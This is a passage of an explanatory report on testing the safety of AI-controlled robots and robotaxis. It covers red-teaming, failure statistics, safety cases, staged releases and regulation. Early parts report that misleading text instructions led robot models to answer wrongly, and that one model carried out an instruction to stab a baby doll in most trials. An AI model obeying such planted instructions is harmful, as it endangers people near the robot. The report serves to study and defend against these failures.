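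Larger models were more accurate but no better at ignoring misleading text. In one model family, the largest answered 72.8% of the unaltered questions correctly and the smallest 68.9%, but both got about 64% wrong when the text contained misleading instructions. Models were most vulnerable on driving and handling objects, where a wrong answer is also most likely to hurt someone.

The best fix was a filter that cleaned up the text, which reduced the rate of errors caused by misleading instructions from 65.6% to 43.9% across nine models. The filter didn't help when the instructions appeared inside an image. Lou and colleagues did not run any robots, so their results don't show how many of the wrong answers would lead to dangerous movements.

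### Forecasting failures without running the robot

In the Google DeepMind study *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues tried to forecast which conditions would make a robot arm fail, without testing the arm in those conditions. They used an AI image editor to change one condition at a time in photographs from the arm's cameras, for example by adding a person or turning the light blue. They produced 100 edited images for each of 12 conditions.

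A program then measured how much each edited image differed from the training images in the arm's internal representation, and flagged the image if the difference exceeded a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the program flagged about 35% of ordinary images, which matched the arm's known failure rate. The predicted success rate for a new condition was the share of images the program didn't flag. If it flagged 40 of 100 images, for example, it would predict a 60% success rate.

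The researchers checked the forecasts for two control models in more than 500 trials on a real arm. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one model and 19 for the other. Those errors are too large for the forecasts to be used to certify a robot, but the method was good at ranking conditions from mild to severe. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce performance far more than having a person stand nearby. The new height cut one model's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, although its training had included objects in many positions.

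The researchers also used the ranking to decide what to fix. They collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions with the worst forecasts. Success in those conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. It also rose two- to fivefold under other lighting and backgrounds, for which they had collected no new data.

These trials measured whether the arm could grasp an object, not whether it was safe. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used an AI video model to generate what would happen as the robot moved. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of Google DeepMind's robot model. The simulator was good at ranking the versions, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved.

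The researchers used simulated scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. In one scene, the robot hit a person's hand after being told to grab a block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The robot did the same things when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. But the simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, so they could not reveal a danger that takes longer to develop, such as a blanket left on a heater.

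### What a clean result means

A red team that finds no failures may not have tested thoroughly. In *LEASH* (2026), a test of a safety system for AI-controlled robots, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each on a real robot. But a model that causes harm in one run out of five would still cause none in 13 runs about 5% of the time.

Larger tests provide more evidence, but only about the kinds of scene they include. Suppose testers draw 300 knife handovers at random from a large collection of household scenes, and the example robot passes them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing so. The rate is therefore probably below 1% for scenes like those. A rate just under 1% may still be too high, since 50,000 robots each handing over one knife a day would have nearly 500 dangerous handovers daily on average.

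The overall figure can also hide a serious gap. The table divides the 300 scenes by type, and the last column shows, for each type, the failure rate at which the robot would still have a 5% chance of passing every scene.

| Scene | Number drawn | Failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One adult alone | 240 | 1.2% |
| Pet or second adult nearby | 54 | 5.4% |
| Child within reach | 6 | 39% |
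| Person on a staircase | 0 | Any rate |

The robot could fail more than a third of the time near children and still have a reasonable chance of a perfect score. Testers learn nothing about how it handles staircases, because none of the scenes they drew included one. They could fix this by deciding in advance how many scenes of each type to include, with more for the most severe hazards.

This calculation doesn't work if the team chose the 300 scenes because they looked difficult. Finding no failures in difficult scenes is reassuring, but the team can't use that result to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's own tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

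### Objections to red-team evidence

Testers may share the designers' blind spots. Automated searches can find weaknesses that people wouldn't guess, such as the one involving the table's height, but people still chose the 12 conditions in that study and the kinds of harm in RedVLA. Outsiders and accident reports from similar robots can widen the search, though gaps will remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that red teams sometimes miss flaws, and that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Likewise, a team that tests humanoids one at a time could miss failures that occur when ten of them meet in a corridor.

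Simulators also get physical effects wrong. The image editor in Majumdar and colleagues' study changed the lighting without changing the shadows, and it could not represent a change in an object's weight. The video model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere. Zhang and colleagues and Choromanski and colleagues found that failures from simulation also happened on real robots, but this doesn't show how many real failures the simulator missed. To find out, testers also have to run the real robot in scenes that the simulator predicted would be safe. Majumdar and colleagues did this by testing all 12 conditions, including the ones with good forecasts.

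A repair may work only on the scenes in the test. The guard program in RedVLA was less effective on new tasks, and the text filter in RedPhys failed when the misleading instructions appeared in an image instead. Repairs do sometimes generalise, as the extra training data did in Majumdar and colleagues' study. Testers can check whether a repair generalises by keeping some scenes secret from the engineers until they have finished it.

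The hardest objection to red teaming to answer is that the maker usually pays or employs the testers. A team that wants more work from the maker has a reason not to delay a launch. In-house teams publish some embarrassing failures, as when Google DeepMind's researchers reported that their own robot had hit a hand, but outsiders cannot tell what they left out. Lindahl (2025), in an article from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes a study in which every AI model failed tests involving physical harm, abuse or unlawful behaviour. The study called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

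Independent testers are beginning to appear. Robocurve, which developed Inspect Robots, was founded in 2026 and offers to evaluate other companies' robots, according to Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Outside testers still depend on the maker for access, and often for their fee. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the testers itself, charging the maker a fixed fee and receiving the full report directly.

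### What a reviewer should ask to see

Saying that a red team tested a robot is of little use without details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a public summary of a robot model, mentions red-teaming and lists measures such as collision rates, but gives no results for them. It states that most testing involved standing two-armed robots and that the risks of mobile robots were out of scope. A maker that put this model in a walking humanoid would need new tests.

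Results also depend on the exact set-up. Grover cites an earlier test, RoboHarm, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out an instruction to stab a baby doll in 17 of 20 trials. Leet and colleagues took their doll instruction from the same benchmark, but in their tests the model refused most of the time. A buyer who saw only one of these results would be badly misled.

A reviewer, whether a regulator or a warehouse company about to buy 50 robots, should ask for:

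- the forbidden outcomes, with proof that the team wrote them down before testing, and a list of what it left out of scope
- the exact versions of the hardware, software and instructions that the team tested, and any differences from the robot on sale
- the testers' names and employers, who paid them, what access they had and how long they worked
- how they chose the scenes, how many of each type they ran, and how many of those ran on a real robot
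- every harmful attempt as well as every completed harm, graded by severity, alongside the failure rate without any attack
- recordings that let someone else check the scores, since Grover had to change one result after looking at the final images again
- results after repair on scenes that the engineers had never seen, and the effect on ordinary tasks
- the flaws that remain, and what will protect people from each one until the maker fixes it

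## Deciding how much evidence is enough

A reviewer with the red team's results still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to release. To do that, the reviewer needs to estimate how often accidents will happen in ordinary use, so makers run robots under those conditions and count the failures. This works well for common faults. For catastrophic ones, the test would usually take longer than any maker could wait, so the reviewer also needs other evidence.

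### The rule of three

Suppose a robot hands over a knife *n* times without an accident. If each handover has the same probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

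The same rule works for hours of use. Suppose the maker of the example robot wants to show that it has fewer than one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours. A table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the requirement as 30 million hours without a failure, or 46 million for 99% confidence. A thousand robots running nonstop would need about 3.4 years to reach 30 million hours. At the normal 3,000 hours a year each, they would need ten years.

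Even this might not be enough for a large fleet. At exactly one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours, 50,000 robots working 3,000 hours a year would have about 15 a year. To show that the fleet would have fewer than one a year, the maker would need 450 million hours without a catastrophic failure, which would take 1,000 robots 51 years of nonstop running.

The true rate could be much lower than the limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what to expect if the test is the only evidence. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of running another *s* hours without one is t/(t + s), so a system has only an even chance of doubling its failure-free time. After a test of 30 million hours without a catastrophic failure, the full fleet would have a one-in-six chance of completing its first year, which is 150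 million hours, without one.

### Why testing can't reach the rarest failures

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this reasoning to aircraft. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

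They also examined a possible shortcut, tracking how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs and then extending the trend. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

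Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion and explained why progress slows. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data from large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No trial would find a fault like that, but the full example fleet runs for about 17,000 robot-years a year, so each such fault would appear three or four times a year.

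Faster computers now allow far more testing in simulation. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept this but point out that the doubt then moves to whether the test set-up is trustworthy. A robot could complete a billion simulated hours without hurting anyone because the simulator gets the friction of a wet floor wrong. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can afford.

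Some engineers think failure statistics are the wrong tool for software altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the calculations assume a constant chance of failure, which software often doesn't have. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also deny that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. For example, if 1,000 test robots restart every night, they can't reveal a fault that appears only after a week without a restart, however many hours they run in total.

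Daniels and Tudor would rely more on mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, supported by tests. They point out that in nearly 30 years, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the main aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. The record is impressive, but it excludes accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software was meeting its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

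This gap is much wider for a learned robot model, because nobody has written down requirements for most of what it does. Proof is better suited to the small monitor program that limits speed and force. The objection about constant failure rates is correct, but it further undermines the case for testing, because 30 million hours without a failure are weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests if its assumptions fail.

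### What an update does to old evidence

A test result applies only to the software and hardware tested. Daniels and Tudor argue that a new version requires a new test unless the maker can justify carrying over the old results.

If the maker updates the example robot every month, even the full fleet of 50,000 works only 12.5 million hours on each version. If no robot has a catastrophic failure in that time, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one per 4.2 million hours, or about 36 a year across the fleet. The maker therefore can't show a rate as low as one per 10 million hours from a single version's record, however many years the fleet operates.

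Repairs also make it hard to decide how much evidence is enough. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The plant's owner wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies, which required about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed partway through and engineers fixed the fault, the owner would have to decide how much more testing was needed.

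Repeating the same test after a repair is not strict enough, because an early failure is a sign of poor software. Littlewood and Wright calculated that if software fails in the 1,000th emergency, the repaired version should have to pass 5,635 more. They admit that even this is not cautious enough, because their calculation leaves out the possibility that the repair creates a worse fault.

The maker can preserve some evidence by updating the learned model without changing the monitor program. The monitor's record then grows with every hour of use. But a new model may move the robot in ways that create situations the monitor has never handled, so the maker has to check that the old record still applies.

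Moving the robot to a new place can also make old evidence irrelevant. Ladkin and Littlewood require that every past failure was noticed and that future inputs follow the same pattern as past ones. A million hours in warehouses are therefore weak evidence of how the robot will behave near toddlers.

Hidden dependencies make this condition hard to check. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

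### Layers that fail together

If nobody can show that one safeguard is reliable enough, the maker can add another, but this helps less if the same cause can make both fail. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would both fail once in a million times if their failures were independent. If 5% of each one's failures come from a cause that makes both fail, both would fail at least once in 20,000 times (0.05 × 0.001).

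If each of 50,000 robots needs its safeguards once a week, a weakness shared by both safeguards would raise the number of unprotected accidents from two or three a year to 130. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, since the shared cause would disable all three.

The independence of safeguards is also hard to show by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would predict about three joint failures per 100 million hours, more than 300 times too few.

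The best-known experiment on this question comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They tested the idea that if several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote, the majority will correct any one team's mistake. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases, and then Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases.

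Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. In fact, two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases where eight programs failed.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded its numbers. Programmers who had studied at different universities still made some of the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several that others had made too.

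Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who promoted the voting method, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said the students had worked too casually, 200 trial cases were too few, and more disciplined teams at UCLA had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. Counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of Avizienis's former students took part, also found that failures were not independent.

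Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence, but their results also show that voting helps. When three of their programs voted, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%, a factor of about 17. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen by a factor of several hundred. A maker can therefore claim some credit for a second layer, but much less than it would get by multiplying the layers' failure rates.

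AI-written programs have the same problem. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 69 programs that coding agents from five companies had written in three programming languages. The Shape of Code reports that the Pascal programs that passed the initial test had 426 joint failures in a million cases, when six would have been expected if they had failed independently. This is another reason to be cautious about using one AI model to check another's plans for a robot.

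One reason systems built by separate teams fail together, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. A dark, cluttered kitchen is likely to cause errors in both a robot's main model and the model that checks it. Safeguards that work in different ways are a better choice than a second model. Weak motors limit the force of a blow even if every camera and model gets the scene wrong. Engineers should still look for shared causes directly, for example by cutting one power supply at a time and recording everything that stops.

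### What 270 million miles can show

Robotaxis have the largest safety record of any advanced robot used among the public. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

Injury crashes are common enough that we can estimate the reduction fairly precisely from that distance. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, and Waymo's cars had 180. Chance alone might move the 180 up or down by about 26, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. A poor choice of comparison drivers could cause a larger error, and Waymo made the comparison itself. Even so, the difference is large enough that the cars probably prevent many injuries.

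Deaths are much rarer. In the United States, crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance. The miles also come from many software versions, so a serious new fault in the latest one would hardly change the total.

The record provides even less evidence about failures of the whole fleet. A single car has a chance of hitting someone on every mile, so more cars produce more evidence. But a blackout that hits 1,000 cars in the same city counts as one trial, however far the cars have driven. The right units for measuring evidence about fleet-wide failures are therefore blackouts, network outages, software updates and years of operation.

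If a company runs a fleet for five years without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three implies that the rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. An injury-crash rate also leaves out the harm that stopped cars do when they block other people, as Waymo's did in San Francisco in December 2025. Mileage thresholds, such as California's for driverless permits, have the same weakness. To learn about fleet-wide failures, a company has to cause them in simulations and controlled trials, for example by cutting the data connection to 50 cars at once.

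### How a safety case works

No single kind of evidence is enough, so makers in several industries combine several kinds in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case begins with a specific claim, such as "in warehouses, this version of the robot will have fewer than one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours." The makers divide that claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and explain why together they support the main claim.

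*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) argues for direct evidence that the software is dependable, instead of relying on a list of approved practices, because the claim then doesn't depend on whether the practices work. A good track record with earlier products isn't strong evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 83% after four successes.

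A simplified case for the example robot might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The learned model orders a dangerous movement less than once in 1,000 hours | Tests: 3,000 hours of ordinary work without one | The warehouses on the customer list differ from the test sites |
| The monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous movements | Tests: engineers sent it 30,000 dangerous commands and it blocked them all | Real dangerous commands are harder to recognise |
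| No single cause makes both fail | Analysis and design: separate power, sensors and software | The two share a part that nobody listed |
| These figures stay true in use | Monitoring: logs and accident reports from every robot | Staff don't report near misses |

If the first three claims are true, a dangerous movement gets past the monitor less than once in 10 million hours (1,000 × 10,000), which meets the target. The tests took 3,000 hours and 30,000 commands instead of 30 million hours. A simple, separate monitor therefore makes the robot easier to assess as well as safer.

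The saving depends on the third claim. Suppose the model usually makes its mistakes in confusing scenes, and the monitor misses one in 100 dangerous movements in those scenes. A catastrophic failure could then occur once every 100,000 hours, or 1,500 times a year across the full fleet. The argument also covers only what the monitor can measure. The home version must not hand knives to toddlers, and showing that it won't would take a separate argument, probably with weaker evidence.

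Those making the case should also state how confident they are in its assumptions. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that the argument is sound, but the robot will fail once in 10,000 hours if it is wrong. Averaged over both possibilities, the expected rate is about one failure in 900,000 hours, 11 times the target. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Overlooking such doubts may help explain why serious nuclear accidents have happened more often than some industry models predicted.

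Monitoring after release can reveal that the case was wrong. If the true rate were one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours, the first 50 robots would have only a 1.5% chance of having one in their first year. If one does occur in that year, the maker should therefore stop and re-examine the whole argument instead of treating the accident as bad luck.

### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

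The main criticism of safety cases is that their writers know the conclusion before they start. A company that has spent years on a robot asks its engineers to show that the robot is safe, so they look for evidence that it is. Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a belief and overlook what contradicts it.

A safety case can miss a fatal danger when the people involved assume the system is already safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, but it missed the fire danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed a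 plane that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

One remedy is independent review. The reviewers need access to the robots and raw test results, enough time to repeat some of the analysis, and the power to refuse approval. It would help if a regulator chose the reviewers, as with red teams.

Reviewers who only check the maker's argument may accept its framing, so someone should be assigned to argue that the robot is not safe enough and to search for evidence of this. For the example robot, that person might look for dangerous movements that the monitor can't measure, interview warehouse staff about near misses, or check for a part that the model and monitor share. Before each test, the maker should also write down which result would make it delay the release.

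If the case is too weak, the maker can redesign the robot so that safety depends less on complicated software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which planners must not assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems, so any further protection has to come from something other than that software.

The maker can also ask permission for a more limited deployment. Evidence for a limit of one catastrophic failure per million hours might be enough for 50 robots in warehouses, which would then have at most about a 14% chance of such a failure in a year. It would not be enough for 50,000 robots, which could have 150 such failures in a year. These calculations don't determine whether a 14% chance is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that accepting a weaker standard early in a system's life is a social and political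 decision, and that nobody should disguise it by claiming more than the technical evidence can prove. For robots among the public, a regulator should make that decision and set the acceptable risk before seeing the maker's case.

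## Releasing robots in stages

If the evidence supports 50 robots in warehouses but not 50,000 in homes, the maker can release the 50 and use them to gather more evidence. A staged release reduces the number of people a hidden fault can hurt before anyone notices it.

Suppose the example robot has a fault that seriously injures someone once in 100,000 hours of work. If all 50,000 robots started work on the same day, they would injure about four people a day, or more than 120 in the first month. Now suppose the maker first runs 50 robots for a total of 30,000 hours, then 500 robots for 300,000 hours. The fault has a 96% chance of injuring someone before the end of the second step. If the maker stops everything at the first injury, the fault will probably have hurt one person instead of 120.

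### Limits, gates and steps back

Each stage limits what the robots may do. San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) sets out a five-stage plan for robotaxis that limits fleet size, hours, area, speed, type of road and weather. In the first driverless stage, a company could run 50 cars per 250,000 residents, on fair-weather evenings, mainly in residential areas and at up to 25 mph. In the last stage, it could run 1,000 cars per 250,000 residents almost anywhere, at any hour. A plan for a humanoid would also specify what the robot may carry, whether it may use stairs, who may come within its reach and how closely staff must supervise it.

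A gate is the test for moving to the next stage. The San Francisco plan counts crashes and injuries, as well as events that may give earlier warning, such as a car stopping in a traffic lane for more than two minutes or blocking a fire crew. The planners tried the plan on simulated data for an invented company. Frequent long stops kept the company in the fourth stage until April 2027, when it could otherwise have advanced in October 2025.

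Gates that depend on a few events can pass or fail a car by chance. The plan's provisional limit for crashes that only damage property is 132 per 100 million miles, the American average for human drivers. After a million driverless miles, a company with one such crash would pass and a company with two would fail. Cars that crashed as often as the average driver would fail 38% of the time, and cars that crashed twice as often would pass 26% of the time. The planners therefore leave the final decision to the regulator, who would consider how serious each crash was and who caused it, and would have to explain the decision in writing. They describe the plan as a way to manage risk while evidence builds up, and they don't claim that passing a gate proves a car safe.

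A step-back trigger is an event that sends the fleet to an earlier stage or removes one of its permissions. Stepping back works best if it addresses the cause of the problem. In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet after two crashes, according to Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023). Halving the fleet exposed fewer people to the cars but did not correct their software. About six weeks later, a Cruise car dragged a woman who was trapped underneath it.

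The maker should decide before the release what will trigger a pause. The pause can be automatic, but someone who isn't responsible for sales should decide when to resume. For robots used among the public, that person should work for a regulator.

### Five stages for the example robot

The table gives one possible plan. A "serious near miss" is a fall or contact that could have gravely injured someone, whether or not it did.

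| Stage | Limits | Gate for moving on | Step-back trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised trial | 50 robots in closed-off warehouse aisles, at up to 0.5 m/s, with one supervisor for every five | 30,000 hours without a serious near miss, and 300 successful controlled descents | Any injury or failed stop command halts all 50 |
| 2. Work among trained staff | 500 warehouse robots on level floors, at up to 1 m/s, with remote assistance | 300,000 hours without a serious near miss, and a test that cuts one site's network | A grave injury, or two near misses with the same cause, returns the fleet to stage 1 |
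| 3. Large warehouse fleet | 5,000 robots, with stairs allowed | 3 million hours without a serious near miss, and a drill that stops every robot in one city | One fault that stops 5% of the robots cuts the fleet to 500 |
| 4. Volunteers' homes | 500 more robots with weaker motors, in adults-only homes, with no knives, hot loads or stairs | 300,000 hours in homes without a serious near miss, 300 staged scenes for each severe hazard, and an outside review | Any injury to a visitor halts all the home robots |
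| 5. General sale | Up to 50,000 robots, at most doubling at each step, with new tasks and families with children added one at a time | Before each doubling or addition, another outside review and a drill at the new size | A grave injury withdraws the task involved from every robot, and a second returns home robots to stage 4 |

Each of the first four stages would take at least 2.4 months at the robots' normal working hours. The first three would take equally long because the fleet and the required hours both grow tenfold from one stage to the next. Repairs and software updates would add time, since some of the counting would have to start again.

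When the fleet grows this fast, a clean record at one stage doesn't reliably predict one at the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a robot type that has worked 30,000 hours without a serious near miss has only a one-in-11 chance of working another 300,000 without one, if those hours are the only evidence. The maker should therefore expect to step back at least once, and it needs evidence from drills and staged scenes as well as from working hours. Stage 4 starts again with 500 robots because hours worked in warehouses are weak evidence of how safely the robots will work in homes.

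### California's permits

California law requires companies to release self-driving vehicles in stages. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. In June 2025, 30 companies had the first permit, six had the second and three had the third, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers.

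Under the California DMV's 2026 rules, a company has to complete 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, before it can move on. It must also describe its safety case. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says this description must show which standards and methods the company used and how its evidence supports the argument. The company doesn't have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV says can be highly technical and voluminous. This keeps applications manageable, but reviewers can't repeat an analysis from a description of it. The DMV can ask for more information about particular incidents.

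If a car drives 50,000 miles without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. A test of that length can catch a car that often runs red lights or gets stuck, but injuries are much too rare for it to show whether a car is safe. According to the San Francisco plan, human drivers in the United States average about 75 injuries per 100 million miles, or one per 1.3 million. A car that injured people ten times as often would still have a 69% chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone.

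The 500,000-mile requirement is a stronger test. A vehicle ten times as dangerous as the average driver would have only about a 2% chance of a clean record over that distance, though one twice as dangerous would have a 47% chance. Showing that a vehicle kills no more often than sober human drivers would take about 225 million miles without a death.

Distance is also a poor measure of the range of conditions a car has faced. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in ten days, perhaps without meeting heavy rain or a power cut. The San Francisco plan would require two million miles with a safety driver and then a million without one, but it has no legal force because the state issues the permits. California's mileage rule is best seen as a way to keep out cars that are plainly unready. Protection against rarer failures depends on the safety case, monitoring, and the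 DMV's willingness to withdraw permission.

### Waymo loses the freeways

The DMV withdrew a permission it had given Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had paused freeway driving in May, after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that freeway driving resumed in late July. Three Waymo cars then entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

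On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called their repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety and said the entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's fixes, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order became public six days later. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

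The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, and as of 18 November freeway rides had not resumed. The cars still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo says it will keep testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). In effect, Waymo's freeway driving has gone back to the first permit phase. The DMV could restrict freeway driving alone because a permit can treat freeways separately from other roads. A maker that wants the same option for a humanoid has to build software that can switch off one task, such as climbing stairs, without disabling the rest.

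The step back worked better than the gate before it, which had let Waymo return to freeways with the problem unsolved. Counting miles would have been a slow way to find the problem. Suppose a car meets a closure once in every 5,000 freeway miles. In 50,000 miles it would meet only ten, and even if it handled all ten correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 26%. A better gate would test the cars on 300 staged closures with different cones, signs and lighting. Handling all 300 correctly would put the error rate below about 1% on similar closures.

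### The federal approach

The US government mainly regulates how vehicles are built, while states decide who may operate them. Makers certify their own vehicles, and driving software still has no federal minimum standard. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, began work on a national performance standard in July 2026 with a three-year, $5 million partnership.

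Federal law does limit how many of some robotaxis a company can deploy. In the same month, NHTSA gave Amazon's Zoox an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years. Zoox needed the exemption because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. A company whose cars have ordinary controls doesn't need one, so it has no such cap, even if it has little evidence about its software.

In a letter to Congress on 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked lawmakers to "lift restrictive deployment caps" and create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. He also asked for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. If Congress agreed, state orders like the one that stopped Waymo might not apply to companies in the programme, so the federal government would need its own way to withdraw permission quickly.

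For now, regulation relies partly on warnings. In a letter on 8 July, NHTSA told developers that driverless cars showed "a clear pattern" of interfering with police and other emergency crews, but it set no performance standard. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would turn the warning into binding duties.

### Why 5,000 robots need different safeguards from 50

Suppose each working robot asks a remote assistant for help once every 20 hours, and each answer takes two minutes. With 50 robots at work, the requests take up five minutes of every hour, so one assistant can handle them. With 5,000 robots, the requests keep about eight assistants busy, and a company might employ 12 per shift. On an ordinary day, the larger fleet gets equally good help with far fewer staff per robot.

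If a power cut confuses every robot at once, the small fleet's one assistant can clear the queue of requests for help in an hour and 40 minutes, or in under 20 minutes with help from five engineers. The large fleet's 12 assistants need about 14 hours. Clearing that queue in ten minutes would take 1,000 people, so the robots have to be able to handle a power cut without asking for help.

Waymo had this problem during the San Francisco blackout, when its cars sent a spike of confirmation requests. It said afterwards that it had set up its confirmation process during early deployment and was adapting it to a larger fleet, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time.

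Other safeguards also become less effective as the fleet grows. If each robot records one near miss a week, an engineer can watch every recording from 50 robots, but nobody will watch every recording from 5,000. The company will probably use software to choose which recordings people see, and that software will need testing too.

After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, called for extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. A company would have to show it could deal with large-scale failures. Koopman wanted proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, and Cummings wanted federal rules on remote operations, including a requirement for backup staff in case of a catastrophic failure. Both also advised on the San Francisco plan,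 which sets a maximum fleet size for each stage.

### The case against more gates
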